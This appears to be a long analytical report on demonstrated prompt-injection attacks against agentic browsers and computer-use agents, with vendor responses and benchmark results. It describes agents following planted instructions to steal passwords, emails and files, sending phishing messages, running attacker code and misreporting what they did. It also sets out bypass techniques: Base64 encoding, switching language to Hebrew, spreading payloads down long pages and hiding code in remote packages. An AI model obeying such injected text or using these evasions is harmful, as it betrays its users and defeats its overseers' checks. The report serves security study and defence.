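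Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," in a statement quoted by PPC Land. That statement and Brave's finding that a variant still worked could both be true, because Perplexity may have blocked only the comment that Brave first sent. Brave didn't describe the variant. Its finding matters more for users, since an attacker can write a different comment.

*Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* (Tom's Hardware) covered Brave's finding and work by the security firm Guardio, which tested Comet with fake shops and fake CAPTCHAs.

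### The crafted link

LayerX, another security firm, describes an attack it calls CometJacking, in which the attacker puts a malicious prompt in a link rather than in the text of a page. Perplexity lets a web address contain a question for the assistant, so a link can start a conversation. The attacker sends the link by email or places it on a website. When the user clicks it, Comet treats the prompt as a request.

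The link also contains a setting that controls where the assistant looks for its answer. LayerX found that if the assistant didn't recognise the setting's value, it consulted its memory of the user instead of searching the web. The prompt contained a request for personal information from that memory and from connected services such as Gmail, then a request for a short program to send the result to the attacker.

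Perplexity had checks to stop sensitive data from leaving this way. LayerX got around them by having the assistant first convert the data to Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols that anyone can reverse. A check that searches for recognisable personal data will miss an email encoded in Base64.

LayerX used the link to take emails in one demonstration and calendar invitations in another. It isn't consistent about how much an attacker could reach. Its example is an email that the user had asked Comet to rewrite, but it says that its demonstration copied every message in the connected account. For someone who has used Comet for only a few emails, that is the difference between exposing those few and exposing all of their email.

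Olejnik, an independent researcher, also steered Comet with a crafted link, and explains that the browser treats the click as if the user had typed the instruction. CometJacking is therefore a borderline case of indirect prompt injection. It is similar to the forged messages that Lee and colleagues sent to other agentic browsers, but it needs no browser exploit. One fix would be to show the user any prompt that came from a link and wait for approval before running it.

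LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could see no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". The attack was public by 4 October, when The Hacker News covered it in *CometJacking* (2025). According to Valasys Media, Perplexity then told TIME that the original report had been vague, that the company had since fixed the problem after an internal investigation, and that it had found no evidence of exploitation. LayerX's public account is quite specific, but its original report may have been less so.

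ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), published on 6 October, showed that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. ActiveFence later added that Perplexity had reassessed the flaw after publication and classified it as more serious.

### Faint text in a screenshot

Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as barely visible light blue text on a yellow background. When the user asked about a screenshot containing the image, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model along with the question. The model then followed the instructions and used the browser's tools for the attacker.

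A filter on page text can't catch this, because the page's code contains only a reference to the image. The instructions become text only when software reads the image, which happens after the filter has run.

People have trouble seeing the text because both colours are pale, and human eyes pick out small letters mostly by differences in brightness. Software compares the colour values of each pixel, so it can easily separate two pale colours.

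A developer could run a second filter on the text in an image, but only if a separate program extracts that text first. If the model reads the image directly, there is no text to filter beforehand. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used a separate text-recognition step but couldn't confirm it because Comet's code isn't public.

They also tested Fellou, a smaller agentic browser, which had some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted the visible text of a page. Users didn't have to ask for a summary to be exposed. When a user told the assistant to go to a website, Fellou sent the site's content to the model, and instructions in that content could replace the user's request. Willison quotes output from one of the October demonstrations, where an agent plans to find the title of the latest email in Gmail and then open a web address containing that title.

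Brave reported the Fellou problem on 20 August and the Comet one on 1 October, and published both on 21 October 2025. It gave no fix date for either, and Willison noted that he couldn't tell from the post whether the companies had fixed them.

### The calendar invitation

The next day, Perplexity's security team published a post on its defences, calling malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", PPC Land reported. According to Evoke Security (2025), these defences include asking the user to confirm important actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and notifying them when Comet detects something suspicious. Perplexity later added BrowseSafe, another set of defences against injection.

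Also on 22 October, the security company Zenity reported an attack in which neither confirmation nor a notice protected the user. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation led Comet to send a file from the user's computer to an attacker.

The calendar invitation was for a job interview, with plausible names and an agenda at the top and the payload below many blank lines. Zenity's researchers had extracted Comet's system prompt, the standing instructions that Perplexity gives the model, and knew how the browser describes buttons and reminders to the model. They wrote the payload in the same format, claiming that the calendar's normal accept button was broken and directing the agent to another button, which led to the attacker's website.

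The user asked Comet to accept the meeting. The agent opened the attacker's site in the background, so the user still saw the calendar. The site had instructions in Hebrew, because the researchers had found that switching languages helped them get past Comet's safeguards. It also had a real button for accepting the meeting, and clicking it redirected the browser to the folders on the user's computer. The researchers had written the remaining instructions as a treasure hunt. The agent searched the folders, opened a file of dummy passwords that the researchers had left, put its contents into a web address and opened the address, which sent the passwords to the attacker's server.

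The whole attack took less than a minute, according to Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*. In one version, Comet warned the user after the data had gone. In the version that ran in the background, it gave no warning.

Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack, which overstates it a little because the victim has to ask Comet to deal with the invitation. After that, the victim doesn't have to do anything else.

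Perplexity rated the flaw critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026 that stopped the agent from opening any address beginning with `file://`, the prefix for files on the user's machine. Four days later, Zenity bypassed this block by adding the prefix browsers use to display a page's source code. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked, almost four months after the first report.

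This was the strongest fix in the Comet cases because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it was still bypassed, so fixed rules need testing too.

### The password manager

In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, which stores passwords in an encrypted vault. A second post by Zenity Labs, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, describes what a similar invitation could do to a user who had 1Password's browser extension installed and unlocked. In the setup Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website.

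When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, the agent went to that website, searched for a saved login, displayed the password and sent it to the attacker in a URL. It then told the user it had dealt with the meeting.

A longer version of the attack took over the whole 1Password account. 1Password requires both a password and a Secret Key, a long code created on the user's device, to sign in on a new machine. The agent opened the account settings and changed the password to one the attacker had chosen, while the extension filled in the old one. 1Password then offered a recovery document containing the Secret Key, and the agent sent the key and the account's email address to the attacker.

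Multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity at login, would have kept the attacker out of the account but wouldn't have prevented the theft of individual passwords, because the agent already had access to the vault.

Zenity reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but published an advisory on 30 January 2026 and added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask the user before filling in a password, using a pop-up that the agent can't see. By 13 February Perplexity had improved its detection of this kind of injection, made Comet ask for confirmation more often and let users block the agent from chosen sites.

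In its 3 March announcement, Zenity (2026) says that Perplexity addressed the underlying problem before publication. That is fair for the local files but overstates the fix for the password manager. According to Zenity's technical post, blocking the agent from 1Password would have prevented the entire attack, but users have to set up the block themselves. 1Password's automatic sign-in also remained on by default. Users unaware of the attack would still have relied on Comet's detection and confirmation requests, which a new payload might get past.

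### Reliability and real-world use

Each case shows that planted content could cause the harm on the version the researchers tested. The researchers had commercial reasons to publicise their findings, since Brave sells a rival product and LayerX and Zenity sell security tools. Those reasons cast little doubt on the Zenity file attack, because Perplexity reproduced it before fixing it.

The cases don't show how often an attack works, because the researchers published payloads that had worked, and none of them published a count of attempts and successes. Zenity's team set up one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim, then revised the invitation until it succeeded with many different requests. They say an attacker could then use it reliably on a real target at the first attempt.

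An average success rate would be only partly reassuring anyway, because criminals could practise on their own copy of Comet in the same way.

The cases also don't show that criminals have used these attacks. In its coverage of a dispute over a different kind of flaw, SecurityWeek reported that Perplexity said it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users. This is weak evidence of safety, because the agent acts under the user's name and, as Zenity points out, many of its actions would look legitimate in a company's logs. A victim of the 1Password attack might notice only when the old password stopped working.

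## Demonstrated attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025, and researchers began posting attacks on it the same day. Over the following year, LayerX and Zenity, which had both already demonstrated attacks on Comet, attacked Atlas and Claude in Chrome. Zenity also attacked Gemini.

### Atlas in its first weeks

*ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (Gülen, 2025) describes the launch-day attack, in which a few words in a Google Doc could make Atlas carry out commands its user hadn't given. This was ordinary indirect prompt injection, because Atlas read the document for the user and treated part of it as an instruction. Fortune (2025) describes the result as manipulating the agent's behaviour. That is much less serious than emptying a mailbox.

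Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, describes another early demonstration, in which a web page had hidden copy commands attached to its buttons. When the agent clicked a button, the page replaced whatever was on the user's clipboard with a malicious link. If the user later pasted the link, they could land on a phishing site. The attack worked without the model obeying any text, because the page responded to the agent's click as if the user had made it.

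OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, replied on X that the company had tested Atlas extensively and trained the model to ignore malicious instructions.

The security firm NeuralTrust found a weakness in Atlas's address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. An attacker writes a string that looks like a link but is malformed and contains an instruction. Atlas can't open the string as an address, so it passes it to the agent as a request and, according to Particle News, treats it as trusted user intent.

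The attack exploits a flaw in how the browser sorts what the user enters. Training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't help, because the instruction doesn't come from a page. The attacker has to get the string into the address bar, most plausibly by persuading the user to copy and paste it. Atlas could prevent the attack by showing an error whenever text that starts like an address isn't a valid one. Futurism reported that OpenAI didn't respond when The Register asked about the finding.

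LayerX attacked ChatGPT's memory, where ChatGPT keeps details about the user for later conversations:

1. A user who is signed in to ChatGPT clicks a link to the attacker's page.
2. The page makes the browser send a forged request to ChatGPT. The browser attaches the user's credentials, and ChatGPT saves the attacker's instructions as a memory.
3. In a later conversation, ChatGPT consults the memory and follows the instructions.

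The second step is cross-site request forgery and does not involve a model. ChatGPT evidently failed to check where the request came from. Prompt injection begins only in the third step, possibly long after the user has closed the malicious page.

The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas signs them in to ChatGPT by default. SC Media reported that the planted instructions survived restarts and changes of device because the memory belongs to the account.

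LayerX says an attacker could use a planted memory to run remote code and take control of the user's account, browser or other systems. eSecurity Planet's *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser* describes a narrower demonstration, in which ChatGPT wrote code for a programmer and included calls to an attacker's server. The programmer would still have to run that code. LayerX withheld the technical details, according to The Hacker News (2025). This protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the broader claim.

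### LayerX's phishing figures

LayerX also tested whether browsers block malicious pages. Atlas blocked 6 of 103 (5.8%), compared with 53% for Edge, 47% for Chrome, 46% for the AI browser Dia and 7% for Comet.

These figures, which news reports often put next to the memory attack, measure phishing filters. A phishing filter decides whether to warn the user about a page, usually by checking it against known bad sites. The test doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed instructions on any of the 103 pages. A browser with an excellent filter could still have an agent that follows instructions in a Reddit comment, which no filter would block.

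The figures are somewhat relevant to the memory attack because it starts with a malicious link. But the results depend on which pages LayerX chose and how long they had been on blocklists. LayerX also says Atlas users are up to 90% more exposed than Chrome or Edge users, which doesn't quite match its own results, in which Atlas let through about 78% more pages than Chrome and twice as many as Edge.

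LayerX has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells a browser extension that adds security controls. According to TechIntelPro, the company announced that it was the first to support Atlas.

### A game that ended in stolen credentials

In June 2026 LayerX published an attack it calls BioShocking, which worked on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude in Chrome. The user opened the attacker's page and asked the agent to play the game on it. The game rewarded wrong answers, and its last step sent the agent to an address that redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub. All six agents copied login credentials from there and handed them over. The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX had set up for the test.

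LayerX says the game convinced the agents that their actions had no real consequences, so they dropped their safety rules. That may be right, but LayerX doesn't describe a version of the test without the wrong answers. The redirect alone may explain much of the result. Trail of Bits had used a redirect to send Comet to Gmail in 2025, without any game.

The user's request also affects how readily the agent obeys the page. A user who asks an agent to win a game has told it to follow the page's instructions, so it has less reason to question the next one than if the user had asked for a summary. But relying on a game makes the attack harder to deliver, because the victim has to want to play the game.

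LayerX lists these responses:

| Product | Reported | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

In *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Mascellino (2026) repeats this account and says the magazine had contacted the vendors. LayerX doesn't give product versions or the number of attempts. It published eight months after its first reports, so the results can't be treated as a test of the browsers people were using in June.

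### Zenity's demonstrations at Black Hat

Zenity presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. It published detailed accounts of the attacks on Atlas and Claude.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes Atlas as the most hardened agentic browser the firm had tested. The researchers posted a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment sent the agent to Zenity's site, which presented malicious steps as part of the sign-up. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact from the user's account.

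Zenity first had to get past four checks:

| Check in Atlas | How Zenity got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier for malicious pages | It judged one screenful at a time, so the researchers spread the instructions down a long page |
| A classifier for injected instructions | It caught them in English but missed them in Hebrew |
| A check before acting on sensitive sites | It stopped the agent on the way to WhatsApp but not once it was there, and a better cover story satisfied it |
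| A rule in the system prompt to confirm before sending messages | The payload claimed that the user had already agreed |

Zenity largely inferred its descriptions of the classifiers from Atlas's behavior. The researchers noticed the first weakness by accident, when Atlas was more likely to continue on a small laptop screen than on a large monitor. An adaptive attacker would work the same way, and the process required patience more than special access.

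A second attack started the same way and led Atlas to Amazon. The agent filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but would not press the final purchase button. After a couple of days of failed attempts, the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Rufus then told the user that an Xbox was on its way, although the order was for a tablet.

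Zenity concluded that a fixed limit in Atlas's code protected the button. The repeated failures suggest this but don't prove it, since the stop at WhatsApp had also looked like a fixed block until the researchers probed it further. Either way, the limit should have covered the purchase rather than just the button, because Amazon offered another way to buy.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI replied on 17 February and acknowledged "meaningful risks" from prompt injection in agents. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the problems were still unpatched. Atlas was then days from its shutdown. Zenity's demonstrations didn't cover Atlas's successor, ChatGPT Work.

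To attack Claude in Chrome, the attacker only had to send the user an email. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the email looked like an invitation to coffee and contained hidden text, forged turns of conversation and instructions in an image. When the user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, Claude read the message and used its JavaScript tool to run code for the attacker.

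Claude refused code that looked malicious, so Zenity put the harmful part in a software package on its own server. The code in the email appeared only to load a common package and generate an identifier. When Claude ran the code, the package read the user's Gmail inbox, sent the contents to Zenity and returned a valid identifier. Claude then wrote the summary.

The JavaScript tool made this attack much stronger than one that relies on clicks. Lee and colleagues had found that text injection failed against their agents when it required several actions in a row. In this attack, the injection had to succeed only once, and ordinary code did the rest without further decisions by the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had already warned about this tool.

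Zenity also used the attack to give the attacker edit access to every file in the user's Google Drive. It took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts by starting a login or password reset and reading the emailed code. For Slack, a second copy of Claude, run by the attacker, filled in the login page.

In Claude's "ask before acting" mode, the Drive attack required the user to approve a plan, to which the injection had added Google Drive. Zenity's statement that all this happened without a click from the user therefore isn't quite true of that attack. The JavaScript tool ran in that mode without approval for the site.

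Anthropic closed Zenity's first report, dated 27 December 2025, as "informative" a month later. HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's bug reports, closed a second report as a duplicate, and Anthropic said that report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in August that the risks persisted. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a newer classifier that compares each action with the user's request before Claude carries it out. The classifier targets the right weakness, since running code from an unfamiliar server has little to do with summarising email. However, Zenity's account doesn't include a test against this classifier.

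The evidence on Gemini is more limited. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of five products, reports two kinds of attack on Gemini but gives neither the user's exact request nor the number of attempts. Google had named indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to agentic browsers in December 2025, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which sets out its security approach.

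One attack used localhost, the address at which a computer reaches programs running on itself. Developers often leave tools there with little protection because outsiders can't normally connect to them. Gemini and Edge had blocks to keep their agents off localhost, but Zenity says it quickly bypassed both. Through Gemini, the attacker got a command line on the user's machine by using a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code in a browser page. Edge's agent corrupted a database. The attacker also gained control of the machine through Comet, which had no such block.

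The other attack planted false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later read as facts about the user. It required one click, by the user or the agent. Gemini then deleted live servers from the user's Amazon cloud account, Edge leaked the user's browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. Zenity says it disclosed the localhost attacks to Perplexity, Google and Microsoft. *PleaseFix* (Callahan, 2026) reports that some vendors promised mitigations while others called the behaviour intended, but doesn't name the vendors in either group.

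The overview reports a second way to bypass Comet's block on local files, by changing the end of the address instead of the start.

*PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a conference talk by Zenity's co-founder, argues that these weaknesses are design choices and that vendors rely mainly on training the model. Zenity recommends fixed limits in code instead. Its own results only partly support that advice, because Zenity also bypassed the fixed blocks on local files and got around Atlas's purchase limit without breaking it. A fixed limit is easier to test and repair than a model's judgement, but it covers only the cases its designers anticipated.

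### Attacks that need a malicious extension

Some attacks on the same products begin with a malicious browser extension that the victim has already installed. Like a planted comment, the extension uses the agent's authority, but the attacker starts with much more access to the victim's browser. Getting an extension into an app store, or onto the victim's machine some other way, is harder than sending an email.

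The history of Claude in Chrome shows how the two kinds of attack can share a cause. The extension accepted prompts from Anthropic's website so that the site could start practice tasks for new users. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, researchers at Koi found that the extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. A malicious page could exploit this through a hidden frame, without using another extension. Anthropic patched that flaw in early 2026.

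In April LayerX found that the extension still didn't check who was sending the prompts, a flaw it calls ClaudeBleed. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could run a script on claude.ai and give Claude any instruction. When Claude asked for approval, the script kept answering yes until Claude went ahead. When Claude refused to share a file, the script renamed the Share button so that it seemed to request feedback. LayerX got Claude to share a private Google Drive file, send emails and copy source code from GitHub.

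LayerX reported this on 27 April 2026. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. The version it released on 6 May kept that part and added approval steps, which LayerX bypassed. Anthropic also restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks in May.

In July, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks by faking a click on claude.ai, because Claude's extension didn't check whether a click came from a person. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. In the default mode the user has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs immediately. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw in version 1.0.80.

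Manifold submitted its report to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which the company said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July.

Some of the coverage made the July flaw sound worse than it was. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) treats it together with ClaudeBleed, in which the attacker could write the prompt. With the July flaw's nine fixed tasks, the attacker can make Claude read the mail but can't tell it where to send the contents. LayerX had found that a web page can't read Claude's side panel, so a forged click alone doesn't obviously deliver anything to the attacker. The flaw is more dangerous when combined with Zenity's method, because a forged click could make Claude read a malicious email already in the inbox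 without waiting for the user to ask.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a comparable flaw in Chrome that let an extension with basic permissions take over the Gemini panel. According to Security MEA's *Vulnerability in Chrome Allowed Extensions to Hijack New Gemini Panel*, the attacker could then use the camera and microphone, take screenshots of any site and read local files. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026.

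In September, researchers broadened malicious-extension attacks to several products under the name BragJack. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as targets, along with Claude in Chrome.

### User action, reach and persistence

| Attack | What the user did | What it reached | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
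| Google Doc (Atlas) | Had the agent read the document | The agent's behaviour | Nothing reported |
| Disguised address (Atlas) | Entered it in the address bar | Potentially any signed-in site | Nothing by itself |
| Forged memory request (ChatGPT) | Clicked a link | ChatGPT's memory | The planted memory |
| BioShocking (six products) | Asked the agent to play a game | GitHub | The stolen credentials, until changed |
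| Comment on X (Atlas) | Asked to join a newsletter | WhatsApp and Amazon | The messages and the order |
| Email (Claude) | Asked for a summary, and approved a plan in some cases | Gmail, Drive, Slack, X and Claude | Access to the Drive files |
| Planted history (Gemini, Edge, Atlas) | Clicked once, or the agent did | Amazon's cloud, browsing history, GitHub | The history entries and GitHub access |
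| Forged click (Claude) | Installed a malicious extension, and approved the task in the default mode | Gmail, Docs and Calendar | The extension |

The email attack requires the least from the victim, since people use these agents to summarise their inboxes every day and anyone can send them a message. BioShocking requires an unusual request from the user, and the disguised address requires the user to handle the payload personally. A warning not to click suspicious links would help against the memory attack but not against the email attack, because the user never has to open the email.

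Access to a mailbox also gives an attacker the widest reach, because other sites send login codes and password resets there. Zenity got into Slack and X through Gmail, even though the injected email was unrelated to either site. Blocking an agent from Slack therefore protects the Slack account only if the agent also can't read the user's email.

The attacks also differ in what the victim has to clean up. Changing a stolen password makes it useless to the attacker, but a planted memory or false history entry has to be removed separately, and the attacker can open any Drive files shared with them until the user revokes access. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports no confirmed criminal use of Zenity's attacks.

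## Desktop agents led to run an attacker's code

Zenity used Gemini to get a command line on a user's machine, but only because a tool for running code was already open there. Many computer-use agents have a command line from the start. Martin (2024) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* that the first version of Anthropic's agent could run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

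An agent with access to a browser, a file system and a terminal can read an instruction on a web page, download a file from that page and run it. Once the file is running, the attack no longer depends on the model. According to NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, such agents run commands with the same permissions as the signed-in user. The attacker's program can therefore read the user's files, and it can keep running after the agent finishes its task.

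### The Claude download of October 2024

Days after Anthropic released computer use, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to take over a machine that Claude was operating. In *ZombAIs*, Willison (2024) linked to the demonstration on 25 October and described it as roughly the simplest attack that could work.

In *ZombAIs*, his own account on Embrace The Red, Rehberger says he prepared by setting up a command-and-control server, which criminals use to send orders to infected computers. He then built a program that would connect any machine running it to that server, and put the program online.

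Rehberger's first attempts relied on Claude fetching the program with shell commands, but Claude objected to the untrusted address and the download commands. He then tried an approach closer to what works on people. On a new page, he described the program as a support tool, linked to it, and asked the reader to download and launch it.

Claude clicked the link. It couldn't find the file in the downloads folder at first, so it searched for it with a shell command. It then made the file executable and ran it. The machine connected to Rehberger's server, which meant he could open a command line on the machine.

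Claude worked out the search and permission steps without instructions from the page, as it would have for a legitimate download. It had refused a download that looked like an attack, but then accepted the same program through an ordinary click. NVIDIA describes a similar result with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor blocked a command planted in a GitHub issue but installed a malicious Python package from a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

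Anthropic warned about prompt injection and recommended running the tool in a dedicated virtual machine or container with few privileges, and keeping account logins away from the model. Anthropic's training and classifiers now make such attacks less likely to work, but Claude can also operate the user's own desktop through Claude Code, where it may not be isolated in a separate machine.

### Attempting an attack and completing it

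Rehberger's demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled test that connects an Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine to copies of three web services: a forum like Reddit, the file-sharing service OwnCloud and the chat service RocketChat.

In each test, the user asks the agent to find instructions on one of these sites and carry them out on the computer, for example to install software. The attacker has planted a post, message or file that adds a harmful step, and claims in it that this step must come first. Some steps delete system files or shut down a service, and others send a local file to the attacker. Nine user tasks, 24 harmful goals and four combinations of wording make 864 tests.

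These conditions favour the attacker because the user has told the agent to act on instructions from the web and the attacker has guessed the task correctly.

Liao and colleagues used scripts to check whether the harm had occurred, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. They also had GPT-4o read the record of each run and judge whether the agent had attempted the harmful goal, even if it failed. In the main experiment, the agent started on the page with the payload.

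| Agent | Attempted the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, if the user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, if its checks stop the attack | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took up the attacker's goal more often than its successor but completed it less often, mostly because it was less competent. Its lower completion rate therefore doesn't show that it was safer.

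The gap between attempted and completed attacks was widest for data theft. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted about half of the thefts on the forum and OwnCloud, but no agent completed any. Theft required the agent to find a file, extract its contents and post them somewhere, while one command could delete a folder. A more capable agent that attempted as many thefts would complete more of them.

OpenAI's Operator asked for approval before critical steps and paused when it suspected an injection. For its lower figure, the researchers assumed that the user would then stop the attack. With real users, the figure will fall somewhere between the two Operator rows, depending on how carefully they read such requests.

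Liao and colleagues later ran 50 of the tests from the beginning of the user's task, so the agent had to find the poisoned page itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25 of the 50 attacks. It failed to reach the page in 15 tests and started the harmful step without finishing it in another seven. Because Claude Opus 4.5 was a more capable agent, it had only three such failures and completed 38 of 46 attacks (83%).

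Claude Opus 4.6 reached the page in all 50 tests. It recognised the injection in 25 and carried out the attack in the other 25. This was a real improvement in resistance, because attacks no longer failed due to the model's mistakes in using the computer.

The 83% for Opus 4.5 comes from 50 tests that the researchers picked because they had the highest success rates against earlier agents, so it doesn't mean that most injections worked on the model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the poisoned page, it completed all 50 attacks, compared with 42.9% of the full benchmark. The choice of tests and starting point can therefore more than double an agent's attack success rate.

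### Instructions in plain view

RedTeamCUA's payloads were text in posts, messages and files. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) put theirs in pop-ups, chat messages and emails, where a screenshot would show them. These payloads were readable text, unlike the pixel-level changes to images that some other attacks use. The researchers assumed that the user had left the agent to work alone.

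The benchmark has 306 tests on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. About 72% of them involve files or commands on the computer. The researchers gave two Claude models full access to a machine inside a container and averaged the results over three runs:

| Site | Sonnet 3.5: attempted / completed | Sonnet 3.7: attempted / completed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6% / 4.4% | 47.8% / 31.7% |
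| Booking.com | 17.8% / 12.2% | 59.4% / 36.7% |
| BBC News | 1.1% / 0% | 19.4% / 16.7% |
| Messenger | 53.9% / 51.3% | 59.0% / 46.2% |
| Email | 46.2% / 44.9% | 38.5% / 37.2% |

An incomplete attack can still do damage. If the attacker wants the agent to upload a file and then delete it, an agent that only uploads it has still given the attacker the file. Cao and colleagues call this partial execution and separate it from attempts in which the agent achieved nothing. The rate of actual harm therefore lies somewhere between the completion rate, which leaves out partial thefts, and the attempt rate, which includes harmless failures.

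VPI-Bench averages results across runs, which also makes its figures hard to compare with RedTeamCUA's. An attack that works in one of three runs counts as a full success in RedTeamCUA but as a third of a success in VPI-Bench.

Payloads worked better when they resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in a browser-only agent, attempted the attacker's task in 97% of tests when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user had asked for summaries.

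Browser-only agents were more vulnerable overall, with attacks succeeding up to 100% of the time on some sites. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that the defences in Anthropic's computer-use tool gave some protection, but their data only partly support that. With Sonnet 3.7, the browser-only agent completed 100% of attacks on Amazon, far more than the computer-use agent, but only 16.7% on Messenger, where the computer-use agent completed 46.2%. The two kinds of agent also faced different sets of tests.

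OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, tests desktop agents in a virtual machine. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes it as covering misuse, injection and misbehaviour. Only the injection tests involve a third party, so an overall score would combine injection with other problems.

OS-Harm uses a language model to judge the results. Liao and colleagues object that the injected text could mislead the judge as well as the agent. The same objection applies to their own attempt rates and to VPI-Bench. VPI-Bench partly addresses it by having three models vote. The combined verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

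### Tests of newer models

In October 2026, Seip and colleagues adapted 65 RedTeamCUA tests and removed clues, such as local web addresses, that might reveal to the agent that it was in a test. Attacks succeeded in 38.5% of the tests against GPT-5.6 Luna, with one run per test, and in 46.2% against Qwen3.8-27B, where an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Neither agent had extra defences. Both finished the user's own task in more than 95% of runs, so a user who checked only whether the software had been installed would usually have seen nothing wrong.

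Seip and colleagues also wrote 78 tests in which the attacker changes a detail of the user's task instead of adding a new step. In some, the user wants a plugin for a text editor, and the top forum answer links to a malicious copy of the plugin's code, with fake replies vouching for it. The attacks succeeded in 38.5% of the 78 tests with GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.6% with Qwen. Telling the agent to stick to the user's request wouldn't help much, because the agent is already trying to install the plugin the user wants but gets it from the wrong place.

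Claude did better in a small trial with Anthropic's default safeguards on. On ten tasks that the researchers considered hard, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every user task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by emailing a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague, not by running the attacker's code. Ten tasks are too few to show that the failure rate is low, because an agent that failed against one attack in five would resist all ten about 11% of the time.

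Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents that work only through a terminal, with payloads in files, settings and command output. Across 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to a language-model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks of the machine. The judge counted any run in which the injection influenced the agent's actions, so its figure is closer to an attempt rate. Individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The averages include models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they don't describe current products.

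Results are mixed on whether a warning in the agent's standing instructions helps. Nguyen and colleagues found that stricter instructions cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, but made some models worse at the user's tasks. Liao and colleagues still saw attack success rates near 50% on their 50 high-risk tests, and Cao and colleagues found that a warning helped some agents and hurt others. Developers would have to test the warning on their own agent.

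Some "malware" tests measure carelessness with code, which matters on a desktop, but an agent can fail them without any injected instruction. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent runs a harmful script without reading it first, and in several of its tests the user directly asked the agent to run that script.

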